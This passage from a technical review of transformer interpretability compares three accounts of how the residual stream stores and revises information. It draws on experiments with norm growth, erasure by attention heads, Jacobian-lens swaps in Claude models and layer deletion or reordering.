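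The calculation probably overstates the loss in two ways. It uses one rate for the whole network, but *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that the first and last layers change the stream's length a lot and the middle layers change it little. A feature written just after the early growth could keep most of its share through the middle of such a network. The calculation also assumes that new writes are unrelated to the old feature. A write at right angles to the stream must be about 30% as long as the stream to lengthen it by 4.5%, because √(1 + 0.3²) ≈ 1.045. In GPT2-XL the outputs were too short for that, so the growth must come partly from layers writing along directions that the stream already contains. These layers therefore renew some existing content, which could be useful features or only a constant component that every token shares.

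### The curse of depth

The residual stream also grows with depth in models other than GPT-2. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found that its norm grows rapidly in Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta, while the sublayers' outputs grow more slowly. Relative to the stream, the layers' contributions stay roughly steady through the first half of the network, drop sharply around the middle, and rise again only in the last few layers.

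Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, treat the same growth as a fault. They removed single layers from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models and, without retraining, tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Removing a layer beyond about the 18th usually made little difference. The direction of the stream also changed less and less with depth, and in the last third of LLaMA2-13B it hardly changed from one layer to the next. In BERT-Large, an older model that normalises the stream itself after each addition, the late layers mattered most. Sun and colleagues then trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalise, and found the same contrast.

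Their explanation is that normalisation multiplies a small change ε to a stream x by about √d/‖x‖ before it reaches the next sublayer, so the sublayer's output changes less when ‖x‖ is larger. The Jacobian is a product of factors (I + G), and each G shrinks towards zero as ‖x‖ grows, unless larger weights compensate. A deep layer then comes close to copying its input. Sun and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions about the weights and activations, that the variance of the stream grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. If the growth is exponential, the last layers of a very deep network have almost no effect.

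This partly supports the first view. Layers that nearly copy their input barely change what is stored, so whatever has survived to the middle of the network should stay in place to the end. But the remedy that Sun and colleagues propose counts against the idea that the stream must grow so that new content can outweigh old content. They multiply each layer's normalised input by 1/√l, where l is the layer number, which makes late layers write less. In a 130-million-parameter model, this cut the final variance from 175 to about 25, which corresponds to a stream about 2.6 times shorter, so an early feature of fixed length would keep about 2.6 times the share. The change improved the models, although it should have made them worse if outweighing old content were essential. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 17.02 to 15.71 at one billion parameters, and the training loss of a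 seven-billion-parameter model fell from 2.69 to 2.50.

Later work supports the claim that growing variance weakens deep layers more than it supports 1/√l scaling as a fix. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that, among models of the same width, deeper ones end with higher variance and make poorer use of their layers. *SiameseNorm* (2026) also reports near-exponential growth, so deep layers must learn ever larger outputs to have any effect. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), however, models with the 1/√l scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while a design that widens the stream instead of damping it kept improving up to 512. The MMLU results may also understate what late layers do. Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on MMLU but a larger effect on mathematics.

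### Erasure in a four-layer model

Outweighing is passive, and a managed store should also contain components that delete. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a small research model with four layers and a stream of 512 dimensions. For each component's output b, they measured how much of it the stream x still contained at later points:

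$$\text{PR}(x, b) = \frac{x \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}.$$

A ratio of one means the output is fully present, and zero means it is gone. Across 300 samples of training text, the output of one attention head, head 2 of layer 0 (the first layer), consistently disappeared. The ratio stayed near one through layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 write in the opposite direction to that output, and together they remove about 91% of it in the median case.

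Janiak and colleagues tested whether the six heads were responding to the first head's output or writing in that direction for an unrelated reason. They subtracted that output from the input that determines what the layer-2 heads write, and left it in the stream for everything else. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so the six heads were evidently reading the earlier output and writing its negative.

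Erasure of this kind can mislead researchers. A common method, direct logit attribution, multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix to estimate how much the component raises the score of each possible next token. The estimate is reliable only if the output survives to the last layer. Given the text "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly predicts "bottom", and the method attributes part of the higher score for "bottom" over "top" to the layer-0 head. But when Janiak and colleagues replaced that head's input with unrelated text, its attribution stayed the same, so the head could not have been using the sentence. The same replacement greatly changed the attributions of other heads that had ranked highly. On ordinary training text, the erasing heads cancelled on average about 61% of the layer-0 head's apparent contribution.

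The experiment shows that a trained transformer can delete most of an earlier write in a single layer, despite normalisation. It covers one head in one small model, and Janiak and colleagues did not test whether any component later uses the cleared directions. The idea that heads delete earlier writes to make room motivated their search, but it is still a guess.

### Erasure in large models

Csordás and colleagues looked for erasure in Llama 3.1 70B by taking the cosine between each layer's output and the stream it was added to. A negative value suggests the layer is removing existing content, a positive value suggests it is strengthening that content, and zero suggests it is writing something new. After a short positive phase near the start, most layers in the first half had negative values. Around the middle, where the relative contributions drop, the sign flipped and later layers mostly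 strengthened existing content. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extends the measure to more models and uses the point where the sign changes to estimate how much of its depth a model uses.

This pattern would fit a store that clears intermediate results early and then amplifies the answer. But the evidence is coarse. Csordás and colleagues used ten mathematics problems for most of these measurements, and they acknowledge that the cosine gives little information about individual features in superposition. For example, a layer that erases one feature while strengthening another equally would score zero.

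*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the outputs of adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2 in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. If the two output vectors have equal length, the second layer undoes about a fifth of what the first one wrote. The effect is absent before training and grows during it. When the researchers doubled one layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, which shows that the next layer is responding to the previous one.

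The reversal comes at the next layer, and layers further apart do not oppose each other on average. This timing is strange for a memory short of space, which would work best if a feature were deleted after several layers had used it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that do not fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the wrong ones. The stream at any depth would then hold both lasting features and candidates about to be removed. They did not test this hypothesis directly. Their main evidence for selective removal was that the next layer almost completely reverses some of the main directions in the previous layer's output and strengthens others.

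*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) found a more mechanical cause. Most current models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies a value it reads by a gate that depends on a second direction. The usual gate functions dip slightly below zero when the gate is closed, so the neuron still passes on a small negative multiple of the value. If the neuron writes along the direction it reads, a closed gate makes it subtract a little of that direction. At a typical token, between 62% and 83% of the gates in the models studied were closed. Together, these neurons make the next MLP write against an average direction by 15% to 46% of its size.

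To test whether this removal is selective, Dam and Gopalakrishnan compared how MLPs respond to the previous layer's actual output and to that layer's output at a different token. The MLPs opposed the other token's output at least as strongly. It also produced the pattern of reversed and strengthened directions that Patrawala and colleagues took as a sign of selection. Dam and Gopalakrishnan also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B a little more while gradually removing the negative part of the gate function. The average cosine between adjacent outputs rose from −0.184 to +0.021, while in a control run with the usual gate it was −0.170. The altered model predicted text less well, so the negative part is useful, though not necessarily for deletion.

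The same mechanism may explain an apparent contradiction. Gerstner and Schütze found mostly enrichment neurons in early and middle layers, roughly where Csordás and colleagues saw layers erasing. An enrichment neuron subtracts when its gate is closed, and most gates are closed, so layers full of these neurons can on average reduce what they read.

These results support the view's claim about persistence better than its claim about deletion. An MLP's opposition to a write is partly offset by attention and by what the MLP would have written anyway. In the five models where cancellation was clearest, the previous write lost a net 14% to 24% of its length at the next layer. Two layers later, new outputs were on average nearly orthogonal to the original write. A typical write thus seems to lose up to a quarter of its length almost at once, with little sign of further systematic removal. But the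 loss falls on almost everything, whether or not later layers still need it. Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured averages over directions in models of at most eight billion parameters, and about a fifth to a third of individual directions grew instead of shrinking. These averages could hide selective deletion of particular features, which does occur in GELU-4L, and finding it would take a dictionary of features.

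### What the view predicts

If the stream is a shared store, a feature's projection should change little after the early loss until an identifiable component removes it. Sparse autoencoders trained on neighbouring layers should find many matching features, which point in nearly the same direction and are active on the same tokens far more often than chance. If a feature keeps its share of the stream for dozens of layers, later sublayers should be adding to it in proportion to the stream's growth.

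The features that last longest should be those that began with a large share of the residual stream or that later layers amplify. Removing a large, long-lasting feature should change the output more than removing a small one, since later layers have had more chances to read it. Small features that last without amplification, or that determine the output from a tiny share of the stream, would be evidence against this view.

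The view predicts that components erase a feature after its last use and keep those that later layers still use. A large feature resists dilution, but after its last use it also interferes most with reading everything else, so a well-managed store should delete it first. A very large feature that stays to the end while carrying almost no information about the input would be hard to reconcile with such a store, and massive activations may be features of this kind.

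## Second view: a small part of the stream serves as working memory

On the second view, only the J-space serves as working memory, and it explains less than a tenth of the residual stream's variance. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic made the main case for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. They found that the directions the Jacobian lens picks out carry values that the model computes and uses without writing them in its output.

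A model has more lens vectors than its stream has dimensions, so combinations of them can usually reproduce any activation. What sets the J-space apart is a limit on how many vectors a combination may use. For an activation h, the researchers look for the closest approximation of the form

$$\hat{h} = \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k,$$

where the v_i are lens vectors, S is a small set of them, and k is usually 25 or less. The approximation ĥ is the activation's J-space component, and h − ĥ is the remainder. Layer numbers in this work run from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the network.

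### Why a network might need one

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains responses to the paper, written at Anthropic's invitation. In one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the 2021 paper with Elhage, argues from first principles that a language model should have some kind of working memory.

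Current models can work out (3 + 4) × 2 in a single forward pass. The natural method is to add 3 and 4 first to get 7, which appears in neither the question nor the answer, so one layer has to compute it and a later layer has to use it. Layers pass information to each other only through the stream, so the 7 must be in it. Nanda expects it to be represented as a direction because features in general seem to be directions.

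Nanda expects circuits to share a direction for 7, rather than each having its own, because of research on how models recall facts. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves many facts about him at the token "Jordan", before anything in the text makes his sport or his city relevant. Many circuits might need "basketball" later, and it should be available in the same form when the name is another player's. A consistent direction in each layer would make this possible. Where only one circuit produces a value and only one other circuit reads it, a shared direction has no advantage, and the value may be passed some other way.

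Nanda also guesses that these directions should lie close to those of output words because the best way for the model to use a concept is sometimes to output its word. Training adjusts many circuits a little at a time, and if their adjustments share even a small component in the word's output direction, that component adds up while the other differences cancel. The match should be rough, since many concepts have no token of their own.

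The argument makes a shared format likely, but it gives little evidence about how long any value stays in the stream. It would still hold if one layer wrote a value and the next layer used it up.

### Values that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer

The simplest test uses the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to work out that the animal is a spider to continue it with "8". The Anthropic researchers found "spider" in the lens readout at intermediate layers. When they replaced the lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" at every token position, the answer changed to "6".

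Another swap changed the model's planned rhyme. Given "The soldier marched into the night" as the first line of a couplet, the model already had "fight" in its J-space at the start of the second line, which it ended with "the coming fight". When "fight" was replaced with "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme also changed, so the model must have been using the planned rhyme to choose the words leading up to it.

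In a larger test, the researchers took 50 factual prompts, each with one unstated step, and swapped the intermediate for a random alternative of the same kind. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions worked substantially less often. Swapping the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, which is evidence that the model uses "spider" to reach "8".

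An arithmetic problem shows the timing in more detail. To solve (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 needs 21, then 42, then 49. None of the three numbers appeared in the lens readout during the first third of the network. They then rose through the rankings together, but 21 reached the top first, around layer 71, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers.

The researchers confirmed this timing without the lens. They averaged the activations over many prompts in which the first sum was 21, did the same for prompts in which it was some other number, and added the difference to the stream at a single layer. Replacing 21 in this way changed the answer only at around layer 71. Replacing 42 worked at around layer 79, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers. Each value therefore mattered for a short stretch of layers, and changing 21 did nothing once the model had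 computed 42. This resembles a scratchpad for one calculation more than the long-lasting store described in the first view.

Swaps in Sonnet 4.5 showed that later layers operate on these numbers. Replacing 42 with 63 pushed the model towards 70, which is 63 + 7, while replacing 21 with 63 pushed it towards 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" also gave 70. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space, and only its result enters.

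### One value, many uses

If the J-space has the shared format that Nanda describes, a single swap should change the answers to many different questions. The Anthropic researchers took prompts about France, such as ones asking for its capital, language and continent, and replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space the same way each time. The model gave China's capital, language and continent.

They repeated the test with 16 questions about countries, months, animals and number words, for a total of 192 swaps. The fitting answer came first in 76 of them, or 40%, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number swaps did. Success depended on how closely the stream had pointed along the original word's lens vector before the swap.

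The failure on numbers has two possible explanations. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, as the ineffective swaps of 4 and 17 also suggest. Or it may hold them in the J-space's shared format, but along directions that the lens vectors for number tokens do not match. The second explanation involves a known weakness of the lens, which has one vector per token and so cannot identify a concept that takes several tokens to write. For example, it detects "blackmail" only as the fragment "black".

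To get around this limit, the researchers built a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that stop just before the word, then averaged the activations at the stopping point. From these averages, they computed the directions that best distinguish the words. On prompts whose hidden step was a word of one to four tokens, the Jacobian lens got much worse at both reading and swapping as the word got longer, while the template lens worked about equally well at every length. Swapping the template lens vector for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the Jacobian lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth" did not. Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes gives the final answer too early. The results show that the working memory, if there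 is one, isn't limited to single-token words, but they don't establish how large a feature it can hold.

### Tasks that bypass the J-space

Many tasks don't use the J-space, even when they depend on information that the model reads from it for other tasks. In one experiment, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage with various instructions and swapped "Spanish" for "French" across the instruction tokens. In another, they gave it text broken into lines of equal length and swapped every number in the forties for the matching number in the sixties, at every position.

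| Task | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the country's currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |
| Give the length of a line in characters | 46 | 65 |
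| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| Continue the text, breaking lines at the right place | Break at the usual width | Break at the usual width |

The pattern held over eight passages for language and eleven for line length. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens readout about equally often in all the language tasks, including those that didn't use it, so a word's presence in the J-space doesn't guarantee that the current task uses it. Line lengths, by contrast, almost never appeared in the readout unless the question required them.

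The language swap did not change the Spanish passage, so the model could have continued in Spanish by copying the style of the preceding words. That explanation works less well for line breaks, because the number swap covered every position. In that case, the model must track the length in some other form, and the model converts it into a J-space number only when a question needs one.

### Removing the J-space

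In a broader test, the Anthropic researchers found the ten most active lens vectors at each token position and deleted the stream's projection onto them, varying how many layers the ablation covered. They excluded the vectors for the words the model was most likely to output next. Ablating the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on two-hop prompts from near perfect to near zero. Ablation changed the model's predictions on ordinary text much less.

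They also ran 14 tasks on Sonnet 4.5. Scores barely fell on five of them, even under the widest ablation: multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment and judging grammar. On seven others, scores fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 with its J-space intact: decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, two-hop reasoning, translating and writing sonnets. The last two tasks used the same set of school mathematics problems, with and without written working. Scores held up much better when the model wrote out its steps, and the researchers conclude that the written text did some of what the J-space otherwise does. But writing out steps also makes each forward pass easier, so the comparison does not show whether ablation interfered with holding the intermediate values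 or with computing them.

Some of this damage may come from losing upcoming output rather than intermediate results, because the researchers spared the likely next words but not those the model might have used a few tokens later. Most of the tasks that suffered require the model to produce words that are not yet in the text. The exam and the trivia questions both test factual knowledge, but only the exam lists the possible answers. Nanda has a similar reservation about another of the paper's experiments, in which deleting lens vectors may simply have stopped the model from saying certain words. The swaps of 21 and 42 are better evidence for a working memory because the inserted numbers never appeared in the output.

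### Does the choice of vectors decide the result?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a more basic objection in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*. The lens selects directions by their effect on what a model may say, and Hoel asks how such directions could fail to take part in reasoning. He argues that the J-space is unfalsifiable as a measure of consciousness, and the same doubt applies to treating it as memory. On his most deflationary reading, the J-space reflects only that the model converts internal processing into output at a fairly constant rate, starting at some depth and accumulating from there.

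That reading does not easily explain the intermediates. The model is not about to output "spider", and changing "spider" changes a different word. The Jacobian lens is also worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token through most of the network, which would be odd if it mainly detected words the model was preparing to output. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who also contributed to the commentary, think that no one could have predicted the results from the method alone. But they accept part of the objection. A method designed to find vectors with large effects will naturally find vectors with wide influence, so wide influence is weak evidence that the vectors belong to one system. In their terms, the experiments establish a privileged set of representations, but perhaps not a single stream with shared rules for what enters and leaves.

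The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space is the most open to the charge of unfalsifiability. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that independence from the J-space could serve as a definition of "automatic" in a language model, which would make the claim true by definition. The paper acknowledges that its authors cannot yet predict which tasks will need the J-space. Until someone can, a failed swap can be explained away by saying that the task was automatic or that the lens vector was inaccurate. Individual predictions are still testable, because the country swap could have left the answers unchanged and the intermediate and answer swaps could have worked at the same depth.

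### The layers where it works

Several measurements place the working range between about layer 38 and layer 92. Similarities among lens vectors divide the network into an early block, a long middle block and a short late block. From about a third of the way through the network, each readout concentrates on a few words, and the same word tends to rank first across neighbouring tokens. In the last few layers, the readout switches to the next word of the output.

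All of these measurements rely on the lens, whose readouts are noisy in the first third of the network. Early layers may contain nothing of this kind, or the lens may be unable to read them, as Yan and colleagues' analysis of its errors suggests.

An experiment with blended inputs gives partly independent evidence. The researchers replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two, (1 − α)e_B + αe_A, in 40 sentences and for 16 pairs of countries. At each layer, they measured where the resulting activation h_α lay on the line between the two unmixed cases:

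$$p = \frac{(h_\alpha - h_0)\cdot(h_1 - h_0)}{\lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert^2}.$$

A p of 0 means that the activation looks like country B, and a p of 1 means that it looks like country A. In early layers, p rose smoothly with α. From about layer 38, p stayed near 0 or 1 and jumped from one to the other at a threshold value of α. Even with the most ambiguous mixtures, most individual activations in the middle layers looked like a single country.

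Hoel reads this as nothing more than a model settling on one interpretation, as it must when the input is ambiguous. The depth is still informative, because the model settles long before the output and the measurement does not use the lens. The result is weaker evidence about the J-space in particular, because the rest of the activation also settled on one country, though slightly later and less sharply. The change was already under way by about layer 21, so the experiment is better evidence for a real transition in the first half of the network than for a boundary at exactly layer 38.

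The J-space's role may also change within the range. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that implied a concept, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. When they deleted the lens vector for "France" in layers 38 to 54, the model could still name the country, but it said "France" about five times as often when asked for a different one. Deleting the word's vector in layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. The early vector seems to help the model keep track of what to avoid, while the late one is closer to an intention to say the word.

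### How much it holds

To estimate capacity, the Anthropic researchers added lens vectors to the approximation ĥ one at a time, until the next one improved it no more than a random direction would. In the workspace layers, this typically happened at about 25 vectors.

Twenty-five vectors is far more than the number of items human working memory holds. Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists whose work inspired the study, point out that several vectors may describe one object, so 25 vectors need not mean 25 ideas. For example, when Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark", its readout already contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". Butlin and co-authors note that the estimate could also be too low, because the lens misses concepts that have no token.

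Experiments with lists of 80 words come closer to counting ideas. The researchers counted a word as present if it ranked among the top 25 in any workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any time, however long the list grew. Only one or two were present in any single layer, so the model seems to hold more words by keeping different ones in different layers. When the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list was present after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. The model was evidently representing the category through the words that belong to it.

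New categories replaced old ones in the readout. After eight animals, a single colour was enough to fill the readout with colours, and the animals mostly disappeared. Within a category, words stayed long after the model had read them, so the change of subject mattered more than the passage of time. This resembles how human working memory updates, except that each readout came from a different comma, and each comma has its own stream. The model left the animals out of a new vector rather than erasing them from an old one, and the old vectors remained available to attention.

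The J-space also shows some interference under load. The researchers told the model to copy a sentence while thinking about two things. Two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, appeared on the same tokens about as often as they would by chance. When the model thought about a concept and a small sum, tokens that had one present also had the other only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control. The interference affected the sum more, and its answer appeared somewhere in the readouts in 72% of trials instead of 95%. This drop is modest compared with what people experience when they try to do two demanding tasks at once.

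The model has even less deliberate control over the contents of the J-space. Telling it to think about a topic while copying brought the topic into the J-space, but just mentioning the topic had nearly the same effect. Telling the model that the topic was irrelevant reduced the topic's presence, but forbidding the model to think about it had little effect.

### Tests on open models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's models. Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, using a lens they fitted on 25 short texts. Nanda considers the core claims replicated and the evidence for a working memory overwhelming, but he is less sure how that memory is structured.

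The individual results are mixed. Swaps only weakly changed what Qwen reported. The layers again fell into blocks, but less cleanly, and the middle range looked like two or three overlapping bands. Tests with several languages and with misspelt words worked, but the poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda attributes to a weaker model or to mistakes in the experiment. On two-hop facts, swapping the intermediate had some effect, but swapping the answer always had more.

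That last result does not reproduce the most important part of the Claude finding. If swapping "Paris" always works better than swapping "France", Qwen may not be computing "Paris" from "France". It could be combining a general sense of "French" with "capital city" in a single step, and swapping "France" would then work only because its vector overlaps with that of "Paris". Nanda suspects the facts were too easy and harder ones would separate the two. For now, the best causal evidence that a model reasons through its J-space comes from Claude.

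In a new finding from the Qwen work, Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" appeared in the readout when a text was ambiguous, for instance at the end of a line that might or might not be verse. Pushing the stream away from these tokens made Qwen miss puns and rhymes more often, but merely deleting their directions had little effect. The result is preliminary, but if it holds up, the J-space may contain a record of which operation the model is carrying out, as well as the values it works on.

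Other tests on open models mainly evaluate the lens as a reading tool. The failed replication on GPT-2 may reveal little about working memory, because such a small, old model has few multi-step computations to find. The success on Gemma-3-4B-it does not show that the model uses what the lens detects.

### What the view predicts

If the second view is right, a feature's size should be a poor guide to its importance. Small J-space components should determine the results of multi-step reasoning, while much larger parts of the stream should matter mostly for fluent, routine prediction. A change inside the J-space should therefore affect multi-step reasoning much more than an equal-sized change outside it. The view is wrong if changes to the rest of the stream redirect the reasoning just as well while the J-space component stays fixed.

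Intermediate results should last as long as later steps need them and then stop mattering, as 21 did once the model had reached 42. Changing a value after its last use should have no effect, even if the value is still large. The first view predicts that large features last a long time, whereas this one predicts that many values are kept briefly and a few, such as a planned rhyme, are kept for longer.

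The second view allows a feature's direction to change between layers. In the early workspace layers, the average cosine between a word's lens vector and its output direction rises from near zero to about 0.7 over roughly 20 layers. The output direction is the same at every layer, so the lens vectors must be turning. A word could therefore stay in the J-space throughout these layers, and the Jacobian lens would show it as one lasting word, while tools that match features by direction would identify a series of short-lived features.

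Capacity should be scarce at each token position but not across the whole text, because attention can retrieve information stored at earlier positions. Tasks that need several unrelated values at one position should therefore fail sooner than tasks that can spread the same values over many tokens. Writing down intermediate steps should help most where the J-space is fullest.

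## Third view: each layer revises the stream and little is stored

On the third view, the residual stream holds a running guess about the output, and each layer improves the guess a little, a process researchers call iterative inference. An early write stops mattering once later layers have revised it. The first two views, by contrast, treat at least part of the stream as a place to store results for later layers to use.

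### Improving a guess in small steps

The idea comes from image recognition. In a residual network, or ResNet, each block adds its output to a running vector, as a transformer layer does. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, worked out what training encourages such a block to write. Let ℒ(x) be the loss, or prediction error, that would result from turning the vector x straight into an output. If the writes are small, then in the notation for the stream used earlier,

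$$\mathcal{L}(x_l) = \mathcal{L}(x_{l-1} + \delta_l) \approx \mathcal{L}(x_{l-1}) + \delta_l \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}(x_{l-1}),$$

$$\mathcal{L}(x_K) \approx \mathcal{L}(x_0) + \sum_{l=1}^{K} \delta_l \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}(x_{l-1}).$$

The gradient ∇ℒ points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, and K is the last sublayer. The second line applies the first to every sublayer in turn. The final loss falls if the writes point, on balance, against the gradient. Each term contains only the current state and the next write, so a network can lower its loss even if no layer retrieves what a particular earlier layer wrote.

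For example, suppose the right score for some token is 10, the score starts at 0, and each layer closes a fifth of the remaining gap. The score goes to 2, then 3.6, and reaches 8.9 after ten layers. If a faulty write had started the score at −10, it would still reach 7.9 by then. The error shrinks from 10 to about 1 because each layer partly erases the effect of everything before it.

The layers in the example move towards 10, but a real layer has no access to the right answer and has to use the text to work out which way to revise the guess. So even on this view, layers can discard only the guess. The evidence for it must stay available, either in the same stream or through attention to earlier tokens.

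Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this idea on networks that classify small photographs. The cosine between a block's output and the gradient of the loss was negative in every block, most strongly in the later ones. Those later blocks changed the vector little, and they mainly corrected images that the network had nearly classified correctly. In some networks, however, the first few blocks wrote vectors up to twice as long as the one they received, and removing those blocks made accuracy collapse. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that early blocks build new representations and later blocks refine them.

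### Prediction trajectories

Belrose and colleagues repeated the gradient measurement on Pythia 6.9B, a 32-layer language model. In every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, which is still far more than random vectors of the same dimension would produce.

A cosine of 0.05 means only 0.25% of the write's squared length lies along the gradient. Some of the mismatch is unavoidable, because the gradient depends on which word actually comes next, but most of each write could still serve a purpose other than improving the current guess. The negative sign is also less informative than it looks, because the terms in the sum have to be negative on balance if predictions read from the stream improve between the first layer and the last.

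The tuned lens, from the same work, converts the stream after each layer into a prediction of the final output. Belrose and colleagues call the sequence of these predictions a prediction trajectory, and it tends to converge smoothly on the final output. The directions that most influence the lens's predictions also tend to influence the model's output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the researchers found the directions whose removal most changed the lens's prediction, then removed the same directions from the model's own stream. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. In Pythia 12B, examples that the model had learned late in training tended to need more layers before the top prediction settled. This correlation was positive on all 11 tasks, from 0.16 to 0.66.

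Smooth convergence is weaker evidence for revision than it appears, because a lens fitted to the final output can skip intermediate results, as the tuned lens often did in Sonnet 4.5. The lens's readings could converge smoothly even if the layers were passing separate results to one another.

The tuned-lens work also shows that the stream's format changes with depth. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of different layers in Pythia 12B, which record how the stream's coordinates vary together. After they excluded two outlier coordinates that appear at layer 4, the matrices grew steadily less similar with distance between layers. A lens fitted to one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss of accuracy. This gradual drift fits the view that layers revise the stream better than the view that the stream stores features at fixed addresses. But covariance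 also changes when features keep their directions and only become more or less active, so deciding between the two views requires measuring individual features.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) later used the tuned lens to test how much of the early guess survives in four models, the newest being Llama 3 8B. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with 33% at the last layer. The model dropped about 80% of these early predictions before the last layer, and nearly all of its early predictions of rarer tokens.

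The common words may come from the lens rather than the model. A lens with almost no information to decode would minimise its error by predicting common tokens. Gupta and colleagues report that their checks on the lens support their interpretation, but the tuned lens relies on a constant term in early layers, which is a reason for doubt.

In another experiment, which did not use the lens, they took the stream at the answer position while Pythia 6.9B was judging the sentiment of a sentence, and copied it into the same position and layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice exam question. When they did this in the early layers, the model still answered A, B, C or D, but in the later layers it answered "positive" or "negative". Later layers can therefore replace what early layers have put at that position. However, the exam question was still present in the streams of the earlier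 tokens, so attention could have supplied the information that the copy overwrote.

### Deleting and reordering layers

If every layer makes a small improvement to the same guess, a model should still work when any one layer is deleted or two adjacent layers are swapped. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested both changes on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, without retraining, using a million tokens of varied text. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original next-token accuracy. Deleting or swapping most middle layers had little effect, and swapping did less harm than deletion, but either change to the first layer ruined every model.

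*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) made larger changes to Llama2-7B, running its middle layers in reverse, in random order, or all at once from the same input with their outputs averaged. Performance declined gradually on most tests, and all three arrangements did better than leaving the layers out. The layers therefore contribute something useful even without their usual inputs. Performance fell most on mathematical and reasoning tests, and running the layers all at once was especially harmful on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

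Layer order also matters more over longer distances. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that swapping single layers outside the input layers did little harm to an ordinary model, but swapping blocks of eight layers in the middle reduced its performance to chance.

### What a harmless swap shows

Tolerance of swaps fits the third view, but it also fits a shared store. Let g_i(x) and g_j(x) be what two adjacent layers write when they receive the stream x. Running i before j instead of j before i changes the result by

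$$\big[g_j(x + g_i(x)) - g_j(x)\big] - \big[g_i(x + g_j(x)) - g_i(x)\big].$$

The first bracket is layer j's response to what layer i wrote, and the second is layer i's response to what layer j wrote. The difference is small if neither layer responds to the other, as when they write unrelated items in a stable format. It is also small if both respond in the same way, as when they are copies of one revising step. Swapping two identical layers is always harmless, however strongly each depends on the other, yet *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) treats a harmless swap as a sign that neither layer responds to the other.

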